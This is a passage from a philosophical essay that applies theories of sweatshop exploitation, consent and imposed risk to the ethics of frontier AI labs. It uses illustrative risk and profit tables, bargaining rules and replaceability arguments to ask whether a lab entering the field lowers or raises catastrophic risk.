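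He blames part of the confusion on the phrase "morally worse", which can mean either that an act is more wrong or that its result is less good. A sweatshop can have better results than a firm that stays away, even if its owner acts more wrongly. Ferguson objects that a moral rule should not forbid what it exists to promote. Faraci replies that the objection assumes only results matter, whereas acting fairly may matter in itself.

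Faraci constructs a theory that shows how even someone who thinks only results matter can hold the Reasonable View. In that theory, fairness takes priority over welfare when a person can have both, and welfare takes priority when the two conflict. The owner must pay a fair wage because doing so gives her both, while outsiders can't have both and should settle for the gain in welfare. Faraci admits that this weighting is ad hoc, but he needs it only to show that the view is possible.

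### Four options for an AI lab

To apply these views to an AI lab, we need to know how much each option costs the lab and how much risk it leaves. The figures below are only illustrative, with profit in billions of dollars. Whether a real lab lowers the risk at all depends on what its rivals would do without it.

| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Lab's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out | 20% | 0 |
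| Careless entry | 19.5% | 10 |
| Careful entry | 17.5% | 2 |
| Entry with all profit spent on safety | 17% | 0 |

Assume that the conditions of the nonworseness claim hold, that building violates no moral constraint, and that careful entry treats the public fairly while careless entry does not. None of the philosophers discusses AI developers in these works, so the verdicts are inferences from their principles.

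| | Staying out | Careless entry | Careful entry | All profit spent on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horton | Wrong | Wrong, but preferable to staying out | Wrong on a strict reading | Required |
| Muñoz | Permissible | Wrong if the lab has no prerogative to the extra profit, but no worse than staying out | Permissible if the lab may keep the 2 | Permissible, and the best option |
| Ferguson | Permissible | Wrong, and worse than staying out | Permissible, and better than staying out | Not covered by Weak Non-worseness, since the lab gains nothing |
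| Faraci | Permissible | Wrong, though outsiders should allow it if the lab would otherwise stay out | Permissible | Permissible |

**Horton.** A lab that spends all its profit on safety ends up with the same profit as one that stays out, but it lowers the risk by three percentage points. Costless Rescue therefore implies that staying out is wrong. Careless entry is wrong too, because it also falls short of that option.

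Even careful entry falls short of Horton's principle as Muñoz reads it, because firms must offer at least a break-even deal and the careful lab keeps $2 billion. That money could have removed another half a percentage point of risk, as much as careless entry removes in total. A safety-minded lab that used Horton's principle against a careless rival would also have to defend its own profits.

Horton's principle could make staying out wrong for any company able to enter on these terms, but only if building violates no moral constraint. If it is wrong to expose people to this danger without their consent, for example, entering is not the kind of unobjectionable rescue that Horton requires. Staying out could then be permissible even though entering would make a catastrophe less likely.

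On Muñoz's view, a lab may stay out if it has a prerogative to do so. That prerogative can't rest on money, because the lab keeps no profit whether it stays out or builds and spends all the profit on safety. Perhaps people may refuse to spend their working lives on a dangerous technology even if the work would cost them no money. Muñoz suggests that some sacrifices, such as donating bone marrow, are optional even when someone compensates you for them.

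But prerogatives have limits. Faraci notes in his 2025 article that even if you need not risk your life to save two people, you might have to risk it to save a million. If a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, roughly eight billion people, the 2.5-percentage-point difference in risk between staying out and careful entry amounts to about 200 million expected deaths. A preference for other work would hardly outweigh that. With stakes this high, Muñoz's view may also imply that staying out is wrong.

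Careless entry is permissible on his view only if the lab has a prerogative to keep the extra $8 billion. If the missing precautions had cost nothing, omitting them would be wrong for that reason alone, as in the case of the two children. Since they cost money, the case is closer to Bob's, where Muñoz still needs an account of what is wrong with exploitation. The stakes also count against the lab. Careless entry adds two percentage points of risk compared with careful entry, or about 160 million expected deaths, so the lab keeps $50 per additional expected death. It is hard to believe that anyone has a prerogative to do that.

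On Ferguson's view, building carelessly ranks below staying out only because the lab could have built carefully. If the lab could build only carelessly, doing so would rank above staying out. Faraci similarly concludes that a factory owner who cannot pay a fair wage may pay a low one, and that doing so might be better than hiring nobody.

A lab could therefore defend itself by showing that more care was not a feasible option. Anthropic's refusal to commit on its own to what it recommends for the whole industry also rests on a claim about which options the company has. Outsiders would need evidence about costs to check that claim.

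**Faraci.** If a ban on careless entry would lead the lab to stay out, the ban would raise the risk from 19.5% to 20%, and on the Reasonable View the government should not impose it. But a lab that cared only about money would enter carefully instead, because careful entry still earns it $2 billion, and the ban would then lower the risk to 17.5%. If the government were unsure how the lab would respond, a ban would still lower the expected risk as long as the chance of the lab staying out was below 80%. The ban would not force anyone to build, since the lab could still stay out.

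Faraci recognises that critics of sweatshops may reject his assumption that intervention would end the offer. Given these figures, his view is compatible with strict regulation, although it implies that outsiders should tolerate some wrongdoing when they cannot get anything better.

### Why entering would create a duty to do more

Muñoz, Ferguson and Faraci all allow for a conditional obligation on the lab. It need not build, but if it does, it must build carefully. Such duties can look strange. Faraci imagines a rule that you must give 10% of your income to charity, but only if you give anything at all. The rule seems bizarre because it rests on a single value. If concern for people's welfare doesn't require you to give anything, it's unclear why it would require you to give more once you start.

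Faraci answers that wages involve a second value, fairness in dividing a joint product. There is nothing to divide until the owner hires the worker. Kates makes a similar point with the jointly baked cake.

That answer is hard to apply to AI. A safety-minded lab's reason to enter is to lower the risk, and a careless lab is faulted for not lowering it enough, so the reason and the complaint appeal to the same value, as in the charity rule. The public also does not obviously help to produce the lab's profits as a sweatshop worker helps to produce the owner's.

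For precautions that require no sacrifice, the critic can rely on the case of the two children, where one value is enough. For precautions that require a large sacrifice, a more promising reason is that the lab creates some of the danger itself. Even if its entry lowers the total risk, its own models might cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The people it endangers have a complaint that nobody has against a donor who gives too little. But this argument needs a moral principle about imposing risks on people, which the comparison of totals does not supply.

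*Puzzling Conditional Obligations* (Chappell, 2021) raises a different worry about such duties. If you make a promise, you have to keep it, but you have no reason to make extra promises just so that you can keep them. Breaking a promise is bad, but keeping one may be merely neutral, since if keeping promises were good, you would seem to have a reason to make more of them.

If the duty to build carefully were like the duty to keep a promise, it would give nobody a reason to start building. The labs' argument therefore depends on careful entry doing some positive good, which would give anyone able to build carefully some reason to enter. *Puzzling Conditional Obligations* includes a comparison with schools. Well-off parents who choose private schools do no worse by public schools than adults who choose not to have children, yet nobody thinks that well-off people must have children for the schools'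 sake. Likewise, critics who blame a lab for doing too little to lower the risk should ask why they don't blame capable companies that never tried. Muñoz can answer that those companies have a reason to enter but may stay out if their prerogative to do so is strong enough.

A careless lab might also defend itself by admitting that careful entry would be better, saying that it won't enter carefully, and asking whether it should then stay out. Pummer's article suggests an answer. He imagines that you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that will also kill you by dropping you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would kill you in the same way, but would save the hundred children and also prevent another child from losing a foot. You may refuse to press either. Pressing the first button is wrong, because you could save the foot as well without any further harm to yourself.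 But if you are not going to press the second button, it would be absurd to require you to let the hundred children die.

Pummer calls this a conditional permission, and stresses that it doesn't become an ordinary permission just because you have decided against the better option. Someone who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently, but still ought not to commit murder. Similarly, if building carelessly really does lower the risk, a lab that refuses to take precautions might do better to build carelessly than to stay out, but it would still be acting wrongly.

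Being better than nothing therefore does not show that a lab has been careful enough. In the example, the careless lab can truthfully say that it reduced the risk from 20% to 19.5%. But it still has to explain why it did not reduce the risk to 17.5%, which would have left it with a $2 billion profit.

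## Consent, unfair terms and people outside the deal

The sweatshop debate mostly concerns one group, the workers. A frontier AI developer affects several, so the conditions of the nonworseness claim have to be tested for each group. Customers pay for its models, data workers label and correct the training material, authors wrote much of that material, and everyone else bears the risk.

| | Transaction | Consent | Gain, compared with the lab staying out |
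|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Yes | Usually | Usually, though sometimes a trivial one |
| Data workers | Yes | Usually, under economic pressure | Likely, but it needs checking |
| Authors | Only if they license their work | Only if they license their work | Unclear |
| The public | No | No | Only if the lab's entry makes them safer or better off overall |

### Customers, data workers and authors

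Customers come closest to meeting the conditions. Someone who pays for a chatbot has agreed to a price, can stop paying, and presumably finds the product worth the money. But that is an easy standard to meet. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), a formal account of when AI systems help people, separates trivial benefits from meaningful ones, whereas the nonworseness claim counts both as gains. For example, a voice-controlled speaker that saves someone from reaching for a phone provides a trivial benefit, while a model that builds web pages for a small-business owner may advance a project she has given years to.

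A customer's consent can also be defective. London and Heidari worry that a firm controlling a service people can't easily avoid, such as a site for job applications, could require them to hand over private information. They also note that some chatbots encourage users to believe the software has feelings, which can lead people to disclose things they otherwise wouldn't. Developers also use people's data to improve many systems, and earn money from this without paying the users. Someone who knowingly bought a subscription may never have thought about this use of their data.

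Even perfect consent from customers would cover only the risks to themselves, such as getting bad advice from a model. They can't consent on their neighbours' behalf to the risk that the model helps somebody make a weapon.

London and Heidari list the low pay of data workers, often in poor and middle-income countries, among the worries about exploitation in AI. These workers are in much the same position as sweatshop workers, since they take the job expecting to gain by it. The factory experiments in Ethiopia showed that this expectation can be wrong, so a defender of the developers would need to know what comparable people earned without the work. People also disagree about what wage would be fair. One standard London and Heidari mention gives the larger share of the surplus to whichever party is worse off, which in the sweatshop example means a wage above the $6 of an even split.

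An author who licenses a book for training has made a deal, good or bad. If a developer copies the book without asking, there is no deal for the nonworseness claim to defend. The author also has a stronger claim to a share of the proceeds than the general public, because her work helped to produce the model. Kates's point about the jointly baked cake fits her fairly well, although nobody asked her to contribute. It is harder to say whether she loses. She may find the model useful but also lose commissions to it, and if rivals would train on the same book, one lab's decision to stay out might make little difference to her.

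### Why consent may matter more than fair shares

Ferguson thinks it is a mistake to start, as most theories of exploitation would, by asking whether each group gets a fair share. He assumes that unfair terms are wrong unless something overrides the wrong, and he argues that valid consent does. Consent turns theft into borrowing and assault into a boxing match. It even excuses the sale of cigarettes, which tend to leave the buyer worse off, so it can surely excuse an unfair deal that benefits both sides.

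Ferguson's other example is an old smartwatch. It would have sold for about $75 online, but he thought of offering it to a neighbour for $20 and then gave it to her. He was entitled to ask for the full price or to take nothing, so it would be strange if he weren't also entitled to accept a price in between. He thinks the same is true of labour.

One might object that he was being generous, whereas a worker accepts a low wage because she can't get a higher one. Ferguson replies that two sellers could then willingly agree to the same price, yet only one would be wronged. The difference would depend on what else each seller would have accepted, which the buyer may have no way of knowing.

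If this is right, it supports Powell and Zwolinski's reply to Kates that a worker may give up her claim to a fair wage. Exploitation would then be wrong only where consent is invalid, and the primary wrong would be whatever made it invalid. An employer who lies about a job uses the lie to get bad terms accepted, and the same lie invalidates the consent that would have excused them. Pressure can also invalidate consent if it stops someone from thinking clearly.

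On Ferguson's account, a threat to walk away coerces someone only if walking away would be wrong. A lifeguard who demands $500 before rescuing a swimmer coerces the swimmer, because he has a duty to attempt the rescue. An employer who has no duty to hire anyone does not coerce workers by telling them to take the job or leave it. Ferguson therefore accepts that many sweatshop workers consent validly and that their employers do not wrong them by paying too little.

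This makes consent depend heavily on whether the employer had a duty. A worker might have no acceptable option even though no particular firm owes her a job. Some philosophers think a choice between two unacceptable options is not free enough to count as consent. Ferguson treats such cases as possible coercion, which again depends on the employer's duty. Anyone who finds that too narrow will think that fewer sweatshop workers and data workers have consented than Ferguson does.

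His argument still gives clear results where consent is plainly present or plainly absent. On his view, a data worker who understood the job and wanted it has no complaint about the pay, but one whose employer hid what the work involved does. An author whose book a developer copied has not waived any rights, so if she had a right to control that use, her complaint stands in full.

The public has waived nothing either, and a lab can't use Ferguson's defence of unfair deals against people who never made one. But he doesn't conclude that these people are exploited, because he treats harm to third parties as a separate wrong. When people sell their votes, for example, the resulting inequality of power may harm everyone else, and that can make the sale wrong even if buyer and seller treated each other well. By this reasoning, the public's complaint is about what the lab does to them without permission,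 and dividing the profits better would not resolve it.

AI systems might one day have a complaint too. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers who create systems that merit moral consideration could easily mistreat them in making them safe. They think a system merits such consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. Their main example is Emma, an imagined computer emulation of a human brain, whose developer confines her, monitors her and changes her goals to keep her safe. A developer could also copy such a system cheaply and sell its labour.

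Emma's agreement would prove little if her employer could edit what she wants. Nor can we compare her situation with how she would fare without the developer, since she would not exist. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until they have resolved these problems. If such systems are built anyway, a careful developer that enters the field may protect people partly by harming the systems' interests.

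### Berkey's ten patients

Ferguson sharply distinguishes the parties to a deal from the people outside it. Berkey, in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, thinks Ferguson draws this distinction in the wrong place. Suppose you have one dose of a drug that cost you $10, and ten people will each die without it. You sell it to one of them for 90% of everything she will ever earn, and the other nine die.

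On most theories, you have exploited the buyer and wronged nobody else, since nobody else took part in the sale. Berkey finds that hard to believe, because the buyer is alive and the other nine had begged for the same terms. You owed it to all ten to provide one of them with the dose at a reasonable price. You wronged all ten by breaking that duty, and the nine have, if anything, the stronger complaint.

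A critic could say you wronged all ten by making the offer but exploited only the one who took it. Berkey replies that nobody had a special claim before you chose, so you must have owed each of them the reasonable price from the start.

Berkey then considers a firm that hires 500 people from 10,000 applicants on exploitative terms. The 9,500 it rejects have no contract with it, but their willingness to take the jobs lets it pay the 500 less, so it takes advantage of them as well. Critics of sweatshops usually say that a firm owes fair pay to the people it hires. On Berkey's view, once the firm decides to hire some of those who want the work, it owes this duty to the whole group. Those it turned away might then have a claim to compensation, possibly a strong one, since they tend to be worse off than the people it hired.

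This applies to data work wherever more people want the jobs than get them. It may apply to authors too, because a developer that can choose among thousands of similar books can offer each author less.

Berkey's argument doesn't carry over so easily to the public. Berkey's outsiders wanted a deal and were refused one, and they have a complaint partly because they would gladly have changed places with the people who got it. Someone exposed to the risk of an AI disaster may not want any deal. But the idea that a firm can owe a duty to a large group while dealing with only a few of its members does carry over. If a lab that builds frontier AI must build it carefully, it is natural to say that it owes this care to everyone its models endanger, not only to its customers. Berkey requires that the people complaining have an interest at stake, and everyone alive has one if the danger is extinction.

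### What fair terms would look like

If the public could negotiate with a lab over how careful the lab should be, a bargaining rule from the mathematician John Nash, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, might settle the terms. Under this rule, the two sides measure their gains against having no agreement, and choose the agreement that makes the product of those gains largest. If a seller would take no less than $100 for a phone and a buyer would pay no more than $200, and each dollar matters equally to both, the price should be $150. Each side then gains $50, and no other price gives as large a product.

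For the invented lab with four options, cutting the risk by one percentage point costs $4 billion in profit. If the lab can also choose any level of care in between, Nash's rule gives a risk of 18.5% and a profit of $6 billion. The public gains 1.5 percentage points compared with the 20% risk if the lab stays out, and the lab gains $6 billion, so the product of the two gains is 9. The product is only 5 for both careless entry (19.5% risk and $10 billion profit) and careful entry (17.5% risk and $2 billion profit).

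So under this rule, the lab should be less careful than it could be, which would lead to about 80 million more expected deaths than careful entry. The split would be the same however much the public valued its safety, even if every percentage point counted for a million times more, because one of Nash's assumptions is that the result shouldn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains.

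The rule also takes the situation without a deal as given. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who sells her phone far too cheaply because a burglar has emptied her hotel room and she needs money at once. The bargaining solution shifts against her, although a crime caused her need. Reckless rivals weaken the public's position in the same way. Suppose they were worse, so that the risk without the lab was 22%, while the lab could still reach the same levels of safety at the same cost. Nash's rule would then give careless entry, with a risk of 19.5% and a profit of $10 billion, so by this standard a lab owes less care when its competitors behave worse.

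A basic-needs floor avoids that. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder hold, roughly, that a deal is fair only if the people in it get enough to meet their basic needs. For data workers, that would mean a wage they can live on. For the public, the most basic need is to stay alive, so the standard would be a maximum level of risk.

The lab may be unable to reach this floor. If the floor were a 1% risk, every option in the example would fail, including the one that spends all the profit on safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs. A more workable version would require the lab to spend its profit on safety while the risk is above the floor. In the example, the lab would have to choose the option with a 17% risk, which Horton's principle also requires. But this version might let careless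 developers leave the cost of safety to careful ones, much as people take bigger gambles when somebody else must cover their losses.

The floor is the better standard for risk because it at least takes account of what the public could lose. But it still assumes that once the terms are fair, the lab may impose whatever risk is left.

### The case for a prohibition

Häggström (2025), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, denies this in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. An AI company offers much larger benefits, but it risks eight billion lives, nobody knows the probability, and the company, unlike the driver,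 hasn't asked the people it puts at risk. Häggström concludes that it is impermissible for companies to build ever more powerful AI when they can't meaningfully guarantee that it won't kill everyone.

He permits some risks. Crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off events that end in a global disaster, and nobody should stay at home because of that. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is harder to accept because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

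The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2%, partly because AI might protect people from other dangers. Häggström points out that if this limit applies to each new model separately, the risks add up, and 35 releases at 2% each would make extinction more likely than not. He judges the actual risk to be well into double digits, and notes that Amodei estimated it at 10% to 25% in 2023.

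Häggström asks for democratic consent, not the individual consent a doctor needs from a patient. If each of eight billion people had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead. Democratic consent would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who understood it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. Even then, American voters couldn't consent for people in Kenya or Sweden, which is one reason to want the international agreements he also calls for.

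Some critics of the labs hold a stricter view, closer to the rule against murder. They say nobody may build a machine that could kill everyone, even if others are already building one. By the same reasoning, if several people are plotting to kill Bob, you may not start your own plot that is slightly less likely to succeed. People who hold this view can still care about consequences. They think we are bad at predicting the effects of breaking such rules and very good at finding reasons why our own case is special, so following a firm rule leads to better results than judging each case separately.

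The rule needs a threshold, or it would forbid even trivial risks, such as those of crossing the street. It must also specify which risk counts. Suppose the lab's entry lowers the total risk from 20% to 17.5%, but three percentage points of the remaining risk come from the lab's own models. The critic objects to those three points, while the lab takes credit for the 2.5-point reduction. The critic's concern applies to real labs. Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it.

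### The lesser evil

The labs reply that others would impose the risk anyway. Häggström accepts that this partly explains what the companies do but denies that it excuses them. But preventing a greater evil does sometimes justify a dangerous act, if that evil really would have happened otherwise. A surgeon may operate on a dying patient even though the operation could kill her, and a vaccination campaign may go ahead even though a few people will react badly.

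In both examples, the people exposed to the new danger are also more likely to survive, whereas a person killed to save two others gains nothing. If a lab does lower the total risk of extinction, each person's chance of being killed goes down. The lab also isn't trying to kill anybody, unlike the people plotting against Bob. These differences seem enough to defeat an absolute prohibition.

They don't make consent irrelevant. A surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient who hasn't agreed, however good the odds. London and Heidari set out four conditions for overriding someone's choice for her own good, three of which they take from earlier work:

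- You know what she would choose if she were well informed.
- She is missing some fact that would lead her to choose it.
- You have no way to tell her in the circumstances.
- The burden you put on her is proportionate to what she would otherwise lose.

If a friend boards the wrong train because he is absorbed in conversation, you may drag him off it, but you may not injure him to do so.

London and Heidari wrote these conditions for individuals, and applying them to a whole population is a stretch. Still, a frontier lab plainly fails the third, because it has had years to tell people about the danger and ask for a decision. It is also doubtful that a lab meets the first, since Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race towards superintelligence. A lab could answer that people may want every company to slow down but still want a careful one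 in the race if the others won't. That would be reasonable, but somebody would have to ask people whether they want it.

A lab can't ask each of eight billion people for consent, but it can tell them plainly what risk it is imposing and support laws that would let their governments stop it. Some critics would think considerably better of a developer that campaigned openly for a ban on its own industry. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing and a power to block releases is weaker than a ban. If governments adopted it, the public would have a kind of veto over releases, though not over the decision to build.

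The lesser-evil defence also demands more of a lab than the nonworseness claim does. Someone who has to do harm to prevent a greater harm must do as little harm as possible. In the example, careless entry is a lesser evil than staying out but a greater one than careful entry. A lab using this defence therefore can't enter carelessly and keep the $10 billion. Strictly, even a careful lab must justify keeping its $2 billion, perhaps by showing that it would fall behind without the money.

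Founders about to start an AI company decide for themselves whether it would be the lesser evil, and they are poorly placed to judge. According to Häggström, OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI began out of distrust of OpenAI. The founders of each new company had reason to think theirs was the safer choice, and some of them may have been right.

### Exploitation, imposed risk or both

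A lab gains from its customers and investors, and the danger to everyone else is a by-product, like smoke from a factory. The factory's neighbours may have a serious complaint, but the factory isn't exploiting them, because it isn't using them for anything. "Imposed risk" describes most of what a single lab does to the public better than "exploitation" does.

A lab also exploits people when it uses the danger from its rivals to get easier terms. If it could afford more precautions but persuades the public or a government to accept fewer by pointing out how much worse other developers are, it is profiting from people's vulnerability, much like someone who charges a hiker lost in the desert as much as the hiker can pay for water.

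The answer may differ for the industry as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test for exploitation between groups proposed by the economist John Roemer. Roughly, one group exploits another if it dominates that group, the dominated group would be better off withdrawing with its fair share of society's assets, and the dominant group would then be worse off. Suppose the public could withdraw from frontier AI, giving up the benefits and escaping the danger. Carlsmith's view that the benefits don't currently justify the risk suggests that the public would be better off, and the developers would lose their profits. Roemer was thinking of property ownership, so his test fits AI only loosely. But it compares the present with a world without the whole industry, so a single lab can't answer it by saying that its rivals would build frontier AI anyway.

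For a single lab, the label affects what would put things right. Berkey thinks an exploiter who made $1,000 from a deal, when fair terms would have earned him $500, must give up at least the other $500. That remedy works for data workers and authors, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. The public therefore needs the risk lowered beforehand and a say in whether to accept the risk that remains.

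The label also affects who may interfere. Faraci argued that outsiders should not block an unfair job if the worker would then lose it, because she has accepted the offer and gains from it. The public has accepted no such offer, so a government that restricts a lab on behalf of the people the lab endangers is not breaking up a bargain they made. The government might still choose badly, since driving out a careful lab could leave those people in more danger, but it has a better claim than the lab to decide which risks they should run.

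## What staying out is compared with

For a sweatshop worker, "no deal" is fairly easy to picture. She goes without this job and looks for another. For frontier AI, the same words could describe at least four different worlds, because what happens when a lab stays out depends on everyone else:

1. No one builds frontier AI.
2. Other developers build it as they now would, and the lab is simply missing.
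3. Other developers build it after the lab's staff and money have moved elsewhere, perhaps to those same developers.
4. Governments and developers agree to halt until they know how to build it safely.

The risk of catastrophe is 17.5% if the invented lab enters carefully and 19.5% if it enters carelessly. The other figures here are also invented. The third possible world has two rows because the staff and money could make things better or worse.

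| If the lab stays out | Risk without the lab | Careful entry (17.5%) | Careless entry (19.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one builds | 0% | 17.5 points worse | 19.5 points worse |
| Others build as they now would | 20% | 2.5 points better | 0.5 points better |
| The lab's staff make rivals safer | 17% | 0.5 points worse | 2.5 points worse |
| The lab's staff and money speed up careless rivals | 22% | 4.5 points better | 2.5 points better |
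| Coordinated halt | 5% | 12.5 points worse | 14.5 points worse |

The lab's conduct is the same in every row, yet it counts as a benefit in some and a harm in others.

The choice of baseline may not matter much in ordinary cases of exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can say an employer helped a worker less than he should have, or that he left her worse off than she should have been, and condemn him equally either way. That works because both descriptions fit the same known facts. But with AI, people who choose different baselines often disagree about what rivals would do or what the public has a right to.

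### What would happen without the lab

The second world, which defenders of safety-minded labs usually seem to have in mind, isn't quite possible, because Anthropic's researchers would not have vanished if the company had never opened. Some might have stayed at OpenAI, where Amodei worked on the early GPT models. Carlsmith gives that work as an example of how Anthropic's researchers have sped up AI in the past. Other researchers might be working for governments or non-profits, or trying to make another company's models safer.

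Carlsmith takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. Concentrating them in one company could encourage groupthink, make them reluctant to criticise their employer and leave the field exposed if that company goes wrong. He counts this among the arguments that Anthropic might do more harm than good, and admits that his joining adds to the problem.

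The effect of staying out also depends on where the lab's investors would otherwise have put their money. If they would have backed another AI company, staying out changes total spending on AI very little. It changes the total a good deal if they invested only because they trusted these particular founders.

A coordinated halt looked purely theoretical until recently. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that leading developers work out a way to slow down or pause together, with checks to verify that rivals had done so. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should decide such things (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours of one another.

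Slowing AI development would still fall far short of halting it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles even to slowing down. Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

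No lab can bring about a halt just by staying out, so staying out should not be assigned the 5% risk that goes with a halt. But a lab's decision might change the odds of a halt. Suppose a halt is impossible if the lab enters, but possible if it stays out and campaigns for one. With these figures, staying out is safer than careful entry if the chance of a halt is above one in six, and safer than careless entry if it is above one in thirty.

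On the other hand, a lab at the frontier may find it easier to win support for restraint. But Carlsmith is wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic promoting restraint even when doing so would cripple its business.

### Roemer's test and what people may take with them

Better predictions would not settle which baseline to use. Roemer tests for exploitation by asking whether a group would gain by withdrawing from society, which depends on what its members may take with them. In *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, Roemer (1992) lets them take an equal per-person share of society's productive property. He also requires that the rest of society would lose if the group left with only what it now owns.

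Roemer distinguishes kinds of exploitation by what people would take with them if they withdrew. A medieval serf had to work on the lord's land in return for protection. If the protection was worth little, he would have done better to leave with his own land and labour, and Roemer calls this feudal exploitation. A factory worker who owns nothing might starve if she left on those terms. If she would do better by leaving with an equal share of the machines, Roemer calls her exploitation capitalist. His test for "socialist" exploitation also shares out skills and talents.

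The factory owner's defence in effect uses the serf's terms for leaving, under which the worker takes only what she already has. Because she has very little, the job looks like a favour.

Roemer gives an example in which the deal itself looks harmless. Andrea has a big machine and Bob has a small one. Bob could support himself on his own machine, but he works on Andrea's because he can earn the same living with less labour, and Andrea lives off the profit. Roemer considers Bob exploited, but only because he assumes the unequal division of the machines was unjust to begin with. Someone who thought Andrea had acquired her machine fairly could accept every other fact and conclude that Bob is not exploited.

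For AI, the result depends on what the public could take with it if it withdrew. If people withdrew with only what they have now, they would lose AI products but still face the risk. That would leave them worse off, so on these terms the developers don't exploit them. This corresponds to the world in which others build AI as they now would.

If people also have a right not to be endangered, withdrawing means that no one builds frontier AI, and on Carlsmith's view of the risk the public would be better off. If people could also take a share of the chips and expertise with them, they could build the technology later and more carefully, which is close to a coordinated halt.

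The comparison also depends on what counts as being better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation* records one wording in which Roemer measures this by income and leisure. By that measure, the public might be worse off withdrawing from AI, because the measure leaves out the risk of dying.

A lab and its critics could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the lab harms anyone. But some baselines suit some questions better than others. A lab deciding whether to enter should use the third baseline, since that is what would happen if it stayed out. A government deciding whether to allow the industry can't take for granted that others will build, because its decision affects whether they do.

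When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, it changed its baseline from the risk from its own models to the risk from all developers together. Anthropic says the situation that prompted the change, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

### Replaceability and its limits

Replaceability is the extent to which others would do something if one did not do it oneself. The philosopher William MacAskill applied the idea to jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). In his example, Sophie could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, a slightly less able person would take it and save nine, so by taking it she saves only one extra life a week. If she instead took a well-paid job and gave away most of her pay, nearly all of her donations would be extra money for charity, because the person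 who would otherwise have had that job would probably have given little.

MacAskill uses the same reasoning to defend some jobs that do harm. If Sophie refused to work as an engineer for a petrochemical company, someone else would do the work and cause the same emissions, or perhaps more, since Sophie cares about the climate. In his view, her taking the job leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people her donations help.

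MacAskill recognises that a trader who speculates on wheat may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. If she does less harm overall, he thinks that can still be a reason to take the job. If she does as much harm or more, her donations have to do far more good than the harm she causes.

His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Similarly, a safety-minded lab hopes to run a dangerous business less harmfully than whoever would otherwise run it.

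But Sophie and Schindler filled positions that would have existed anyway, whereas a new lab adds to the number of developers. MacAskill himself contrasts the charity worker, who changes only who does the work, with the donor, who pays for additional workers. In this respect a new lab is more like the donor, although it may sometimes build a system that a rival would have built.

Even for jobs, the argument is easy to overuse. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for having presented it too simply, including as a partial defence of potentially harmful work. If the best candidate refuses a post, the employer may leave it empty or hire someone much less effective. And if half the harm would have happened anyway, the other half can still be a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier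 AI company?* calls such jobs an important option for people who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but warns that they could also do substantial harm.

Replacements leave jobs that also need filling. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the Iteration Effect. If a careful lab hires an engineer from a rival, the rival may hire someone from a university, which then has a gap to fill. The last person in the chain may be someone who would otherwise never have worked on AI. A comparison between the careful lab and its nearest rival leaves out that person and everyone in between.

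Suppose rivals would probably, but not certainly, build frontier AI without the lab. In the example, careful entry leaves a 17.5% risk if rivals build too. If they don't, the lab's system creates a risk, assumed here to be 10%, that nobody would have faced if the lab had stayed out. Careful entry then lowers the total risk only if the chance that rivals would build is above 80%. For a careless lab whose system carries an 18% risk, that chance would have to be above 97%.

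A lab could improve on those figures by stopping when it finds it has no close rival. Anthropic has promised something like this for models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

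Rivals might also build the same thing later. If the lab's absence delayed them by a year, and a year of safety research lowered their risk from 20% to 19%, careful entry would still reduce the risk, but careless entry, with a risk of 19.5%, would increase it.

### How much entry can worsen the race before it stops helping

A little algebra shows how much harm an entrant can do to the race and still lower the total risk. Suppose that some developer is certain to build a decisive system, one powerful enough to determine whether there is a catastrophe. Four quantities matter:

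- *s* is the chance that the entrant builds the decisive system.
- *c* is the risk of catastrophe if it does.
- *r* is the risk if a rival builds the system and the entrant has stayed out.
- *d* is the rise in the rivals' risk that the entrant causes, for example by making them hurry.

If the lab stays out, the total risk is *r*. If it enters, the total is *sc* + (1 − *s*)(*r* + *d*), because the lab builds the decisive system with probability *s* and a rival builds it otherwise. Entry lowers the risk if

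*sc* + (1 − *s*)(*r* + *d*) < *r*.

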